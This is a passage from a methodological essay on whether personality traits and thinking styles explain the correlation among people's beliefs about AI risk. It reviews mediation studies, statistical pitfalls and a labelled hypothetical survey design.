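| General attitude toward AI | −0.30 | −0.35 | 21% | 0.45 |
| Positive feelings about the singularity | −0.58 | −0.56 | 64% | 0.27 |

Variables account for more of the correlation when their content is closer to that of the beliefs. Positive feelings about the singularity account for almost two thirds of it, but they are hardly a separate cause of fearing the singularity. If a researcher called those feelings "optimism" and treated them as a trait, the shared-disposition explanation would look very successful.

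A general attitude toward AI is itself an opinion about AI, and it accounts for only about a fifth of the clustering in beliefs about AI's dangers. A trait that affects those beliefs only by making people like or dislike AI can't account for more than that. Its share is 21% multiplied by the square of its correlation with liking AI. The highest correlation for openness is 0.37, which gives a share of about 3%. The share would be 27% if openness affected each belief about danger as strongly as it affects general opinions of AI.

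## Published mediation tests and how far they reach

Most of the surveys above report how strongly a trait correlates with an opinion about AI. Some studies also estimate how much of a trait's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as how much of personality's effect on liking AI passes through general optimism. Three recent ones concern AI, and the outcome to be explained in each is either a single attitude or a gap between two groups. A fourth study, about errors in reasoning, is closer to a test of whether a trait explains a cluster, because it examines why people who do well on one task tend to do well on others.

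### Risk aversion and the gender gap

*Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a November 2023 survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38.

Respondents also chose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so choosing the guaranteed money suggests risk aversion, and women chose it more often. One proposed explanation is that women see AI as riskier because they are more risk-averse. Another is that they are more exposed to AI, because they hold more of the clerical and service jobs it might replace. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* that the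 researchers used education and occupation as rough measures of exposure.

In Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, Magistro calls risk "a key part of the puzzle". But neither that announcement nor the study's abstract reports how much of the 0.49-point gap risk aversion accounts for.

A single figure for the share of the gender gap that risk aversion explains would be hard to interpret. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, men and women who preferred the gamble saw AI as about equally risky, and a clear gap appeared only among those who chose the guaranteed money. If women worried more only because more of them are risk-averse, men and women who made the same choice should have given the same ratings. Statisticians call the observed pattern moderation,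 meaning the size of one variable's effect depends on another.

This table uses invented figures that fit the overall averages and have no gap among the gamblers.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the guaranteed $1,000 | 80% | 70% |
| Average rating among those who chose it | 5.04 | 4.46 |
| Average rating among those who chose the gamble | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Overall average | 4.87 | 4.38 |

Most of the gap remains whichever group's ratings the researcher adjusts for risk aversion. If men had been as risk-averse as women, their average would have risen by 0.03 points, closing 5% of the gap. If women had been as risk-averse as men, their average would have fallen by 0.08 points, closing 17%.

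The lottery question is also a crude measure of caution. The people who chose the guaranteed money range from slightly to very cautious, and the women among them may be more cautious than the men. A finer measure could therefore account for more of the gap.

The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment. Respondents read about a company considering generative AI and were given a randomly chosen probability that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Men and women supported the plan almost equally when the probability was 100%, but when it was 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98.

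Because the job odds were randomly assigned, they clearly caused the gap in support to open, and women probably don't simply dislike AI whatever its effects. But researchers cannot randomly assign gender or risk aversion, and other differences between men and women could produce the same result. For example, people whose own jobs are at risk, or who feel more sympathy for those who lose theirs, would also react more strongly to bad odds.

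Lower odds make the plan worse on average as well as riskier. The outcome is most uncertain at 50%, and at 30% the company will probably not add jobs. A cleaner test of risk aversion would compare a guaranteed small gain in jobs with a gamble that could bring a large gain or a loss but has the same average result. If risk aversion explains the gap, women should prefer the guaranteed gain more strongly than men do.

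The path from risk aversion to worry also assumes that nothing else influences both. Magistro told Northeastern Global News (*Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, 2026) that women's exclusion from technical fields and how boys and girls are raised are probably part of the explanation. Upbringing could affect both how people choose between lotteries and how they see AI. Familiarity with AI is another possible cause, since Fortune (2026) describes research in which women knew less about how to use AI tools.

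The study comes closest to showing a belief cluster in its results on regulation. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women's support for government intervention changed with the job odds, while men's barely did. Among women, then, changing the odds affected two opinions. But this shared cause was part of the scenario, not a trait, and both opinions were about jobs. Someone could be very worried about layoffs and still think alignment is easy.

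### A positive outlook and attitudes toward AI

Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, proposes that the Big Five traits affect attitudes toward AI through positive orientation, a combination of self-esteem, optimism and satisfaction with life. For example, neurotic people might be gloomier in general and therefore expect less good from AI.

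The data come from an online survey of Polish adults in December 2023. Respondents answered two questions about each personality trait and rated four statements about AI from 1 to 10, including one on its value for humanity. Talik removed 102 of the 1,024 respondents as outliers. This table gives the estimated change in total AI score (4 to 40) for each extra point on a trait scale (2 to 14).

| Trait | Total effect | Effect through positive orientation | Direct effect |
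|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Neuroticism | −0.35 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Agreeableness | −0.12 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

For openness, the effect through positive orientation was only 0.05 and not statistically significant.

Neuroticism is the only trait in the table with a statistically significant total effect. Talik calls this total mediation because the direct effect was no longer significant after he controlled for positive orientation. But the direct effect is half of the total, and its margin of error runs from about −0.39 to 0.05, so the data are compatible with no direct effect and with one as large as the total. A safer conclusion is that positive orientation accounts for roughly half of a small effect.

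Agreeableness is an example of suppression. Agreeable people tended to have a more positive outlook, which was associated with liking AI more. But among people with the same outlook, the more agreeable ones liked AI slightly less, so the two effects nearly canceled out. Talik suggests that agreeable people may have more moral concerns about new technology. This negative direct effect only just reached statistical significance, though, and Talik tested several traits, so it could easily be due to chance.

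The order of the steps is also an assumption, because respondents answered all the questions in the same survey. Positive orientation and neuroticism correlate at −0.43, and either could come first. If a positive outlook makes people less neurotic, the same correlations imply that about 16% of its effect on attitudes toward AI runs through neuroticism. Positive orientation may also look more important than it is because its scale is longer and more reliable than the two-question scales used for the personality traits.

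Talik checked for shared answering habits by testing whether a single factor dominated all the answers. That factor explained 26% of the variation, below the usual limit of 40%. But positive orientation and attitudes toward AI correlated at only 0.15, and a habit much too weak for this test to detect could produce much of that correlation. Removing a tenth of the sample as outliers may also have excluded some people with extreme views, who matter most in a dispute about catastrophe.

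### A mediator that resembles the attitude

The third study's mediator is itself close to an opinion about AI. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an international survey of 543 people that measured internal locus of control (the feeling of being in charge of one's own life) and "AI pessimism aversion" (an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers). The proposed explanation is that people who feel in control of their lives avoid pessimism about AI and therefore like AI more. In the survey, pessimism aversion accounted for part of the association between locus of control and positive attitudes toward AI.

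Pessimism aversion also overlapped strongly with simple questions about positive and negative attitudes toward AI. This severe content overlap makes the mediation result hard to interpret.

Suppose locus of control correlates at 0.2 with scores on a questionnaire about liking AI. A second questionnaire about the same attitude correlates at 0.8 with the first, and therefore at 0.16 with locus of control. If a researcher treats the second questionnaire as a mediator, it will appear to account for 63% of the effect of locus of control on liking AI, even though it measures nothing that the first one doesn't.

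The definition of pessimism aversion is also a problem, because whether someone's optimism about AI is excessive depends on how dangerous AI is, which people on opposite sides of the cruxes disagree about. A researcher who used pessimism aversion as a trait in a study of AI risk would be controlling for part of the belief cluster.

The study also measured risk aversion and found it largely unrelated to pessimism aversion. This surprised the researchers, who had thought cautious people might be less likely to overlook AI's dangers. The gender gap study measured different opinions, so the two results are compatible. But if general caution influenced every belief about AI's dangers, it should have mattered in both studies.

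### Traits behind performance on bias tasks

The best precedent for a trait test comes from research on reasoning. In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (2022), Erceg, Galić and Bubić asked whether one general ability or disposition explains why some people resist many different errors in judgment. Erceg's doctoral thesis, *Decision-making skills and styles as predictors of managerial performance* (2023), includes the study and gives the full correlations.

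In one task, participants had to decide whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals." It doesn't, although the conclusion is true. Another task asked whether they would move a birthday party to a free villa with a pool after paying for a worse venue. Other tasks tested, for example, whether people judged a doctor's decision by its outcome instead of by what the doctor knew at the time.

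The first sample was 253 students in Zagreb, who did ten kinds of task. The second was 210 adults of various ages, who did seven. In both samples, a single factor fitted the scores best, but it was weak, explaining 12% of the variation in the students' scores and 22% in the adults'.

Erceg and his coauthors then tested a model in which numeracy and actively open-minded thinking predict this factor, which in turn predicts performance on each task. It has the same structure as the MIMIC model, with bias tasks in place of cruxes. They measured numeracy with six reflection puzzles, which depend heavily on numerical ability. Numeracy and open-minded thinking together explained 61% of the variation in the factor among the students and 75% among the adults. Numeracy contributed 47 percentage points among the students and 56 among the adults.

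The correlations in the thesis are also enough to calculate the share the traits account for without assuming a factor. This table shows the results for pairs of tasks in the adult sample, using the formula for several traits. The base-rate tasks test whether people use general statistics when a vivid description or story suggests a different answer.

| Pair of tasks | Correlation | Share accounted for | Remaining correlation |
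|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of base-rate task | 0.37 | 55% | 0.21 |
| Syllogisms and base rates | 0.35 | 42% | 0.25 |
| Causal base rates and sunk costs | 0.32 | 52% | 0.18 |
| Syllogisms and sunk costs | 0.10 | 131% | −0.04 |
| Average of all 21 pairs | 0.20 | 59% | 0.10 |

The 131% probably comes from dividing by a small and uncertain number, since each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.14. The average correlation is more stable. Controlling for the puzzles and open-mindedness halves it in the adult sample, from 0.20 to 0.10. Among the students, the two traits account for about 53% of an average correlation of 0.09. Both shares are lower than the 61% and 75% from the factor model, as expected, because that model corrects for random error in the trait measures.

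The puzzles may overlap in content with the tasks they are meant to explain. Both tempt people toward a wrong answer, and the thesis cites earlier researchers who counted the reflection test as a bias task. However, the students also took a numeracy test with four questions on probability, and replacing the puzzles with that test lowers the share among the students only from 53% to 45%. Another study in the thesis found that the tempting wrong answers made no difference to how well the puzzles predicted other results.

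Open-mindedness alone accounts for about 36% of the average correlation among the students and 25% among the adults. A habit such as agreeing with every statement is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers measured open-mindedness with a questionnaire, while the bias tasks required people to solve problems or judge situations. Training is a more plausible confounder for the students, many of whom were studying psychology. A course on statistics and reasoning could improve their scores on the bias tasks and numeracy test, and also teach them to value evidence against their own views.

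Openness correlated at 0.30 with the factor in the adult sample, but it explained nothing more once the researchers controlled for the puzzles and open-mindedness. Emotional stability gave the same result. Fluid intelligence, tested only in the students, also added almost nothing. A study of AI beliefs might similarly find that several traits each predict the cruxes but that one or two account for nearly all the variance the traits explain together.

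These results show that traits can explain a large share of the correlation between tasks, but they will probably explain a smaller share for AI cruxes. One reason is that bias tasks have correct answers, so better reasoning should raise a person's score on all of them. Experts still disagree about the cruxes, and careful reasoners may end up on either side.

The correlations among bias tasks are also low, so the traits have less to explain. The traits accounted for a correlation of about 0.05 among the students and 0.12 among the adults. If they accounted for the same amounts between two cruxes that correlate at 0.5, they would explain only 10% and 23% of that correlation.

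The most important difference is that people don't infer their answer to one bias task from their answer to another. Nearly all of the correlation between tasks must therefore come from common causes, such as ability, disposition or education, and that correlation averages only 0.09 to 0.20. Noisy scores on some tasks lower these figures, but they still suggest that thinking style alone would not create a tight cluster of beliefs.

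### Explaining a gap and explaining a correlation

No published study seems to have done for AI cruxes what Erceg and his coauthors did for bias tasks. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* covers several beliefs, including whether generative AI will raise profits, lower prices and increase hiring, and sorts respondents into four classes by their patterns of answers. But these beliefs are about the economy, and the comparison of average answers controls for characteristics such as age, income and education, not for thinking style.

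The studies of AI attitudes explain a gap between groups or differences in a single attitude. A trait can fully explain a gap and still explain little of why beliefs cluster. If ratings in the gender-gap study have a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 points, which would be normal for a 0–10 scale, the gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between being a woman and seeing AI as risky. If women were more pessimistic than men by the same margin on two cruxes, gender would account for less than 2% of a correlation of 0.5 between those cruxes.

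Even if risk aversion explained the entire gender gap, the two cruxes would still correlate at nearly 0.5 within each gender. Risk aversion might explain some of that correlation too, because it also varies among people of the same gender, but researchers can't infer how much from the size of the gender gap.

A trait can also explain why beliefs cluster without explaining any gap between groups. Suppose men and women are equally optimistic about technology, and this optimism is the only reason two cruxes correlate. Controlling for optimism would then remove the correlation but leave any difference between men's and women's average answers on either crux unchanged.

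A study of one attitude can come closer to a trait test if it measures that attitude with several questions. Talik's four AI statements had a reliability of 0.93, which implies that answers to any two of them correlated at about 0.77 on average. Positive orientation correlated at 0.15 with the total score, and so at about 0.14 with each answer. By the product rule, positive orientation would account for a correlation of about 0.02 between two answers, or between 2% and 3% of the 0.77.

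| Sample | Traits | Answers or scores | Average correlation | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talik, Polish adults | Positive orientation | Four opinions about AI | 0.77 | About 2% |
| Erceg, students | Reflection puzzles and open-mindedness | Ten bias tasks | 0.09 | 53% |
| Erceg, adults | Reflection puzzles and open-mindedness | Seven bias tasks | 0.20 | 59% |

The 2% figure is a poor forecast for the cruxes. The four statements are meant to measure a single attitude, so people who agree with one have an obvious reason to agree with the rest. Questions about timing, goals and the off switch are less closely related, so a trait could explain more of the agreement among them. Positive orientation (a positive outlook on life) is also only one trait. Still, it explains almost none of the agreement among answers to the four statements, even though Talik found that it mediated the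 effects of four personality traits.

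## What partial mediation would and would not mean

Psychologists say a variable partially mediates an effect if it accounts for some of the effect, and fully mediates it if it accounts for all of it. A trait test on AI cruxes will probably give a partial result. Even among bias tasks, where thinking style explained the most, it accounted for little more than half of the average correlation. The labels come from research on mediators, but they are just as troublesome when the trait is a common cause.

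### The trouble with the labels

In practice, researchers choose the label by controlling for the mediator and testing whether the remaining direct effect differs significantly from zero. If it doesn't, they call the mediation full. *Effect Size Measures for Mediation Models* (Preacher and Kelley, 2011) objects that this treats a failure to find a direct effect as evidence that there is none.

One of their examples uses data on 432 high school students in Colorado. Students who valued good grades in 1969 disapproved more of misbehavior in 1970, and reported less of it in 1971. Disapproval accounted for 73% of the link between valuing grades and behaving well. The other 27% was not significant, so by the usual rule this was full mediation. But the 95% interval for disapproval's share ran from 46% to 136%, so the data were also compatible with a share below half.

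The rule also makes full mediation easier to claim with a small sample. Suppose a trait explains the same amount of the correlation between two cruxes in two studies, and the cruxes still correlate at 0.15 in both after the researcher controls for it. With 100 people, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.34, which includes zero, so the researcher can claim full mediation. With 1,000 people, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.21, so the researcher can claim only partial mediation.

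Preacher and Kelley therefore recommend reporting the effect size with an interval. In a trait test, the natural effect size is the amount of correlation that the traits account for. A trait that correlates at 0.2 with each of two cruxes accounts for 0.04 of the correlation between them. With 1,000 people, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.06, so the trait contributes something but can't be the main source of a correlation of 0.5.

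Researchers often calculate such an interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample, and recalculates the estimate for each sample. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these estimates.

### Why the percentage can be unstable

The share of a correlation that a trait accounts for is less stable than the amount, because the share is the amount divided by the original correlation. Suppose a trait contributes 0.04 to a true correlation of 0.10 between two cruxes. Because of sampling error, surveys of 200 people will usually find a correlation between −0.04 and 0.24. This table shows how the share would vary even if the researcher knew the trait's contribution exactly.

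| Observed correlation between the cruxes | Amount accounted for | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 200% |
| −0.02 | 0.04 | −200% |

If the true correlation were 0.50, sampling error would usually keep the share between 7% and 10%.

Influences with opposite signs can make the proportion mediated meaningless, however large the sample. For example, neuroticism might make people expect both that powerful AI will come soon and that alignment will be hard, which would contribute 0.09 to the correlation between those beliefs. But some people might reason that a hard alignment problem will delay powerful AI, which would contribute −0.06. The two beliefs would then correlate at only 0.03, and neuroticism would account for 300% of that. *manymome*, a paper on a program for mediation analysis, describes a function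 that calculates the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

Simulations suggest that the proportion is also unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that over a third of them reported the proportion, including 21 with samples below that size. The review suggests that reporting the indirect effect with its interval may be enough when the sample is small, the signs conflict or the effects are trivial.

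A large percentage can also describe a small effect. In the students' bias tasks, 53% of the average correlation was only about 0.05.

### Sources of the remaining correlation

If the traits explain only part of the correlation between beliefs, at least five things could produce the rest, and several could do so at once. The remaining correlation would not by itself show that people reason from one belief to another.

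| Possible source | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the trait scores | The remaining correlation shrinks when people take the trait test several times and the researcher averages their scores | Better measurement barely changes it |
| Unmeasured traits | Among people with equal trait scores, pessimism about other new technologies still predicts the cruxes | It predicts nothing more |
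| A shared community or source of information | The cluster changes when the community's leading figures change their minds | People with no contact with the community hold the same cluster |
| Shared question wording | The correlation falls when one crux asks for a rating and the other for a date or probability | It is the same in every format |
| Belief-to-belief inference | Evidence about one crux alone also changes answers to another | Only the targeted answer changes |

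Noise is the easiest source to check, because the reliability rule predicts how much of the remaining correlation noise could produce. To test for wording effects, a researcher could randomly give half the respondents a reversed version of one statement, such as "Some AIs will be impossible to turn off". If the correlation is much weaker with the reversed version (after the researcher flips its scoring), part of the original correlation came from the wording.

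American politics is a good example of how groups can create a cluster. In *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009), Baron compared national election surveys from 1972 and 2004. In 1972, opposition to abortion was almost uncorrelated with being a Republican (−0.05) or with opposing government action to guarantee jobs (−0.03). By 2004, those correlations had risen to 0.19 and 0.12. Baron suggests that opponents of abortion joined the Republican Party and then adopted its economic positions. Stable traits alone can't easily explain why two opinions became related over 32 years. If AI beliefs that were once unrelated begin to correlate soon after a prominent group adopts them together, that would similarly suggest that the group's influence led to the correlation.

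Showing that people infer one belief from another requires an experiment. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used survey answers to build a network with arrows from one belief to another. One chain runs from whether people see AI as a risk or an opportunity, through whether they think it makes life easier and whether they think it is uncontrollable, to whether they think it spreads false information. Because the network includes demographics, politics and exposure to AI but not personality, a disposition behind several of the answers could have produced some of the arrows, even though the chain looks like reasoning.

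### An experiment on whether opinions spread

*Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2020) tested whether changing one political opinion changes others. Coppock and Green ran the same experiment on two groups of ordinary Americans, about 5,500 people in all, and on 2,181 elites, such as congressional staffers, journalists and political professionals. Each person read either nothing or one of four newspaper opinion pieces, which criticized the tax code, veterans' health care, bank regulation or government spending on railways. Everyone then answered questions on all four topics.

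The articles were persuasive on their own topics, shifting opinions by 0.42 and about 0.25 standard deviations in the two public samples and by 0.22 among elites. Opinions on other topics hardly moved, with an average shift across all three samples of 1.4% of the shift on the target topic (interval −8% to 6%).

Yet elites' opinions on different topics correlated at 0.22 on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.00 in the public samples. If elites had reached their more consistent opinions by inference, an article about waste in one government program should have made them more suspicious of other programs. Coppock and Green suggest that other people criticize elites for inconsistency, in which case the correlation would come from community pressure.

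AI cruxes may behave differently, because they are more closely related than opinions on railways and veterans' hospitals. Someone who stops believing that AIs will have goals has an obvious reason to worry less that they will resist being switched off. But changing one opinion doesn't always change closely related ones. In another of Coppock and Green's experiments, mentioning employers' religious convictions made people more willing to let them refuse to hire gay people, but not more willing to excuse local officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples. They also cite an exception, a study by other researchers in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights changed opinions on gay rights too.

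A similar experiment on AI would need a message that changes one crux and has no direct bearing on the others. Field's short readings barely changed any opinion, so they could reveal little about whether a change in one belief spreads to others. The Harvard talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raised people's estimates of the risk, their confidence in those estimates, and the priority they gave the problem. People whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29). But a talk about the whole case for catastrophe can change each of these answers directly, so the results don't show whether one change caused another.

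### Sources of the part the traits account for

The part of the correlation that disappears is no easier to interpret, because it doesn't have to come from the traits.

| Possible source | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The trait is a common cause | Trait scores from before people had views on AI predict their later crux answers | Only recent trait scores predict them |
| Content overlap | The share falls when the trait questions name household appliances instead of "technology" | It is the same with either version |
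| Confounding | The trait stops predicting the cruxes among people with the same education and numeracy | It predicts them equally well |
| Reverse causation | A persuasive talk about AI changes people's trait scores weeks later | The talk changes their beliefs but not their scores |

No single observation in the table is decisive. Old trait scores rule out reverse causation, for example, but not a confounder such as upbringing.

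The order of the corrections also matters. Suppose technology optimism accounts for 0.15 of a correlation of 0.50, or 30%, and its scale has a reliability of 0.75. Correcting for noise first would raise the share to 40%. But if retesting with better, equally reliable questions reveals that 0.06 of the 0.15 came from content overlap, that leaves 0.09, and correcting that for noise gives 0.12, or 24%.

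### Traits that tighten the link between beliefs

A trait can also strengthen a belief cluster without making anyone more optimistic or pessimistic. People who enjoy effortful thinking might notice more often that one of their beliefs bears on another, and adjust one to fit. Their views would then be more consistent, but some people would be consistently worried and others consistently calm.

Suppose two cruxes correlate at 0.55 among the half of a sample with the higher need for cognition and at 0.30 among the other half. If both halves have the same average answers and the same spread, the correlation in the whole sample is about 0.43. Need for cognition has no correlation with either crux, so the product of its correlations with the two is zero, and it accounts for 0% of the link between them. A researcher who runs only the standard test will conclude that the trait is irrelevant, although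 the link between the beliefs is nearly twice as strong among people who have more of it.

An interaction test can detect this. The researcher predicts crux B from crux A, the trait, and the product of the two. With T equal to 1 for the high half and 0 for the low half, and the answers in standard scores, the result is:

predicted B = 0.30 × A + 0 × T + 0.25 × (A × T)

In the low half, T is 0, so the slope is 0.30. In the high half, the last term adds 0.25, so the slope is 0.55. The zero in the middle means the trait doesn't shift the answers up or down. The 0.25 is the interaction, and the test is whether it differs from zero. A real study should use the full trait score, because splitting people into halves discards information.

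A study needs roughly 170 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.55 and 0.30. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 0.45 and 0.40, it needs more than 4,000 in each half.

*Contributions of Cognitive-Motivational Factors to the Sense of Identity* gives some reason to expect such an effect. It cites research in which people with a high need for cognition behaved more consistently with their attitudes and were better at reconciling contradictory information. But such people may just answer surveys more carefully. Suppose the underlying opinions correlate at 0.60 in both halves, but the crux answers have a reliability of 0.9 in the high half and 0.5 in the low half. The observed correlations will be 0.54 and 0.30, almost the same as in the example, without any difference in reasoning. The researcher should therefore ask the crux questions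 again a few weeks later and estimate their reliability separately in each half.

More consistent beliefs aren't always better reasoned, either. Shortly after the 2004 American election, Baron showed 171 people pairs of imaginary candidates who differed on two issues, such as same-sex marriage and taxes on high incomes. People who liked a candidate's position on one issue tended to judge that candidate's other position slightly more favorably. Baron calls this "belief overkill", the tendency to bring every argument into line with a favored conclusion. The effect was stronger among people who rarely said that the two issues favored different candidates, though this relationship was clear only after Baron controlled for how quickly people answered.

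A dislike of mixed verdicts could also make AI beliefs cluster more tightly. Someone who has decided that AI companies are reckless may find it uncomfortable to admit that the off switch would probably work. A researcher could distinguish this from careful inference by adding an opinion with no logical link to the cruxes, such as whether AI-generated art has any merit. If high scorers connect goals with the off switch more strongly than other people do, but connect neither with art, that would favor careful inference. Connecting all three would favor overkill.

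### Does a trait explanation discredit the beliefs?

If temperament explains much of the cluster, a critic could say that Renske trusts the off switch partly because she is cheerful about machines. She would be just as cheerful if the off switch were useless, so to that extent her trust isn't a response to evidence, and she should hold it less firmly. This is a debunking argument, an objection to how someone came to hold a belief. It doesn't show that the belief is false.

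Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), makes a related argument about American politics, where opinions correlate even on issues that seem unrelated. In a survey of 406 people, for example, those who considered illegal immigration a serious problem tended to oppose further gun control (a correlation of −0.39). If one side is right about every disputed issue, the other must be wrong more often than if its members were guessing. Joshi finds it hard to see what could make people so reliably wrong about unrelated questions, and concludes that partisans on both sides should be less confident.

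Joshi accepts that one error can cause many others if the questions are related. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get many landing calculations wrong. Similarly, people who are wrong about whether AIs will have goals could infer wrong answers to the other cruxes. Joshi's challenge is therefore weaker if inference produces the cluster than if a trait does.

The main reply to the debunking argument is that some traits may help people find the truth. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* cites evidence that people who reason more reflectively about mathematics also do so about logic, physics and probability. Suppose the reflective half of a population answers each yes-or-no crux correctly 80% of the time, while the other half guesses. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, answers to any two cruxes will correlate at about 0.10. Reflection would fully explain this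 cluster, but only because reflective people were better at working out the answers.

This reply is more convincing for some traits than for others. Joshi discusses negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and points out that the best amount of it depends on how dangerous the world is. The best amount of neuroticism or technology optimism also depends on that, and the disagreement here is about how dangerous AI will be.

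Reflection and need for cognition have a better claim, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, people with higher reflection scores were less inclined to believe political statements, whether true or false. That reluctance could lead someone to reject both sound warnings and sound reassurances about AI. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* describes conflicting findings on need for cognition. People who enjoy thinking seem to care more about accuracy, but their attitudes are also stronger and harder to change, so they may be better at defending whatever they already believe.

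In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden argues that being in a cluster can even be a good sign. In the model, some people think independently and do slightly better than chance on each question, while others copy an opinion leader. If independent thinkers are right 60% of the time on each of five yes-or-no questions, about 8% of them will get all five right, about 5% will give each particular set of answers with one mistake, and about 1% will get everything wrong. The fully correct set is therefore the most common one among independent thinkers, and copying produces the other clusters.

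A person who learns that there are two completely opposed clusters, and that they belong to one, should raise their confidence that they are right about everything from 8% to about 50%. But their confidence in each answer should fall from 60% to about 50%, unless they have another reason to think their cluster is the correct one. Hedden stresses that direct evidence about a question can provide such a reason.

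In the model, independent thinkers' answers to different questions are uncorrelated, so it supports people in clusters less than it may seem to. A strong correlation between cruxes would have to come from people who copy, or from something the model leaves out, such as differences in ability.

### Why the result favors neither side

A trait test applies equally to optimists and pessimists. If low technology optimism explains why some people are pessimistic about both alignment and the off switch, high technology optimism explains to the same extent why others are optimistic about both. Rescoring both cruxes so that high numbers mean optimism changes the sign of both trait correlations but not their product. The share the trait accounts for is therefore the same whichever side is right.

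If the trait's influence is small, a debunking argument could also justify only a small adjustment. If a trait correlates at 0.2 with people's estimates of the risk, and those estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, someone one standard deviation above average on the trait tends to give an estimate about five points higher than the average person. Subtracting those five points would make sense only if the average person had the right temperament for judging AI, and a trait test provides no evidence of that.

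Forecasts about nearer events could provide some evidence. Researchers could measure people's traits, ask them to predict developments in AI over the next year, and see which traits correlate with accuracy. If reflective people did better both on developments that happened and on ones that didn't, that would be a reason to give their views on the cruxes more weight, but a limited one. Differences in short-term expectations explained little of the disagreement in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and someone who is good at predicting next year's AI systems may be no better than others at judging whether anyone could control a superintelligent one.

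## A worked study from recruitment to result

The following study and its results are invented, but the survey panels that might host it are real. The study is preregistered, meaning the researchers publish their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. They want to know how much of the correlation among six cruxes can be explained by five traits. They recruit 2,000 American adults and, separately, about 300 AI experts.

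### Finding the experts

The experts could come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Fewer people answer any one survey. For example, *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) summarizes responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

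Murphy and colleagues describe the experts by age, gender, education, continent, experience, employer and ties to effective altruism. They describe the public by age, gender, race, income, education and political party. None of these variables measures personality or thinking style, so the researchers would have to add those measures themselves.

The panel's closest measure to a trait is forecasting skill. Murphy and colleagues had scores for 832 members of the public on 24 earlier questions about topics such as the weather and share prices. The more accurate half predicted less progress than the other half on 28% of 68 forecasts about AI, and more progress on 22%. The two halves didn't clearly differ on the rest. Forecasting skill therefore doesn't seem to shift opinions about AI progress in one direction, though opinions about danger might be different.

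Adding trait tests is practical. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) developed tests that predict how well people forecast (*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*), and several of these researchers work with the institute. The main cost is paying the experts for their time. LEAP experts receive about $167 per survey, so one extra session for 277 of them would cost about $46,000.

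Trait scores may already exist for some of the superforecasters, most of whom qualified through a geopolitical forecasting tournament more than ten years ago. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted success in such a tournament. One participant's score sheet from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited and tested forecasters, includes the Cognitive Reflection Test and a scale that separates "foxes", who draw on many ideas, from "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea.

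If the institute could match such old scores to current answers, it would have trait measurements from before most people had views on advanced AI, which would make reverse causation much less likely. But with 58 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.25. The organizers also picked superforecasters for their accuracy, which the same traits predict, so the superforecasters' scores probably vary less than other people's.

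LEAP has two drawbacks as a host. Its members know that the panel is about AI, so researchers can't measure their traits before revealing the topic. The panel also disproportionately attracts people with ties to effective altruism, who made up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of those who responded.

Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting the sample to correct for this hardly changed the typical forecast, but it could still change correlations. If people with these ties differ from other experts by one standard deviation on each of two otherwise unrelated cruxes, the cruxes will correlate at 0.11 when 14% of the sample has such ties and at 0.17 when 28% does. The researchers should therefore calculate every correlation with and without the weights.

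### Finding the public

LEAP is too small to supply 2,000 members of the public, and most of its public members have already taken part in long forecasting projects, so they probably enjoy effortful thinking more than most people do. A general panel would suit the study better. NORC's American household panel, AmeriSpeak, has more than 70,000 members available for surveys, according to the *AmeriSpeak technical overview*.

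The study has three sessions, so the researchers need to invite many more people than they want to keep. USC's *A Panel of 1,800 Los Angeles Residents* gives average response rates of 70–80% per survey. In one wave of a panel run for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,617 of 2,678 invited members (60%) took part. If the researchers invite 5,000 people and 75% of those remaining take each session, about 2,100 will finish, compared with 1,080 if the rate is 60%.

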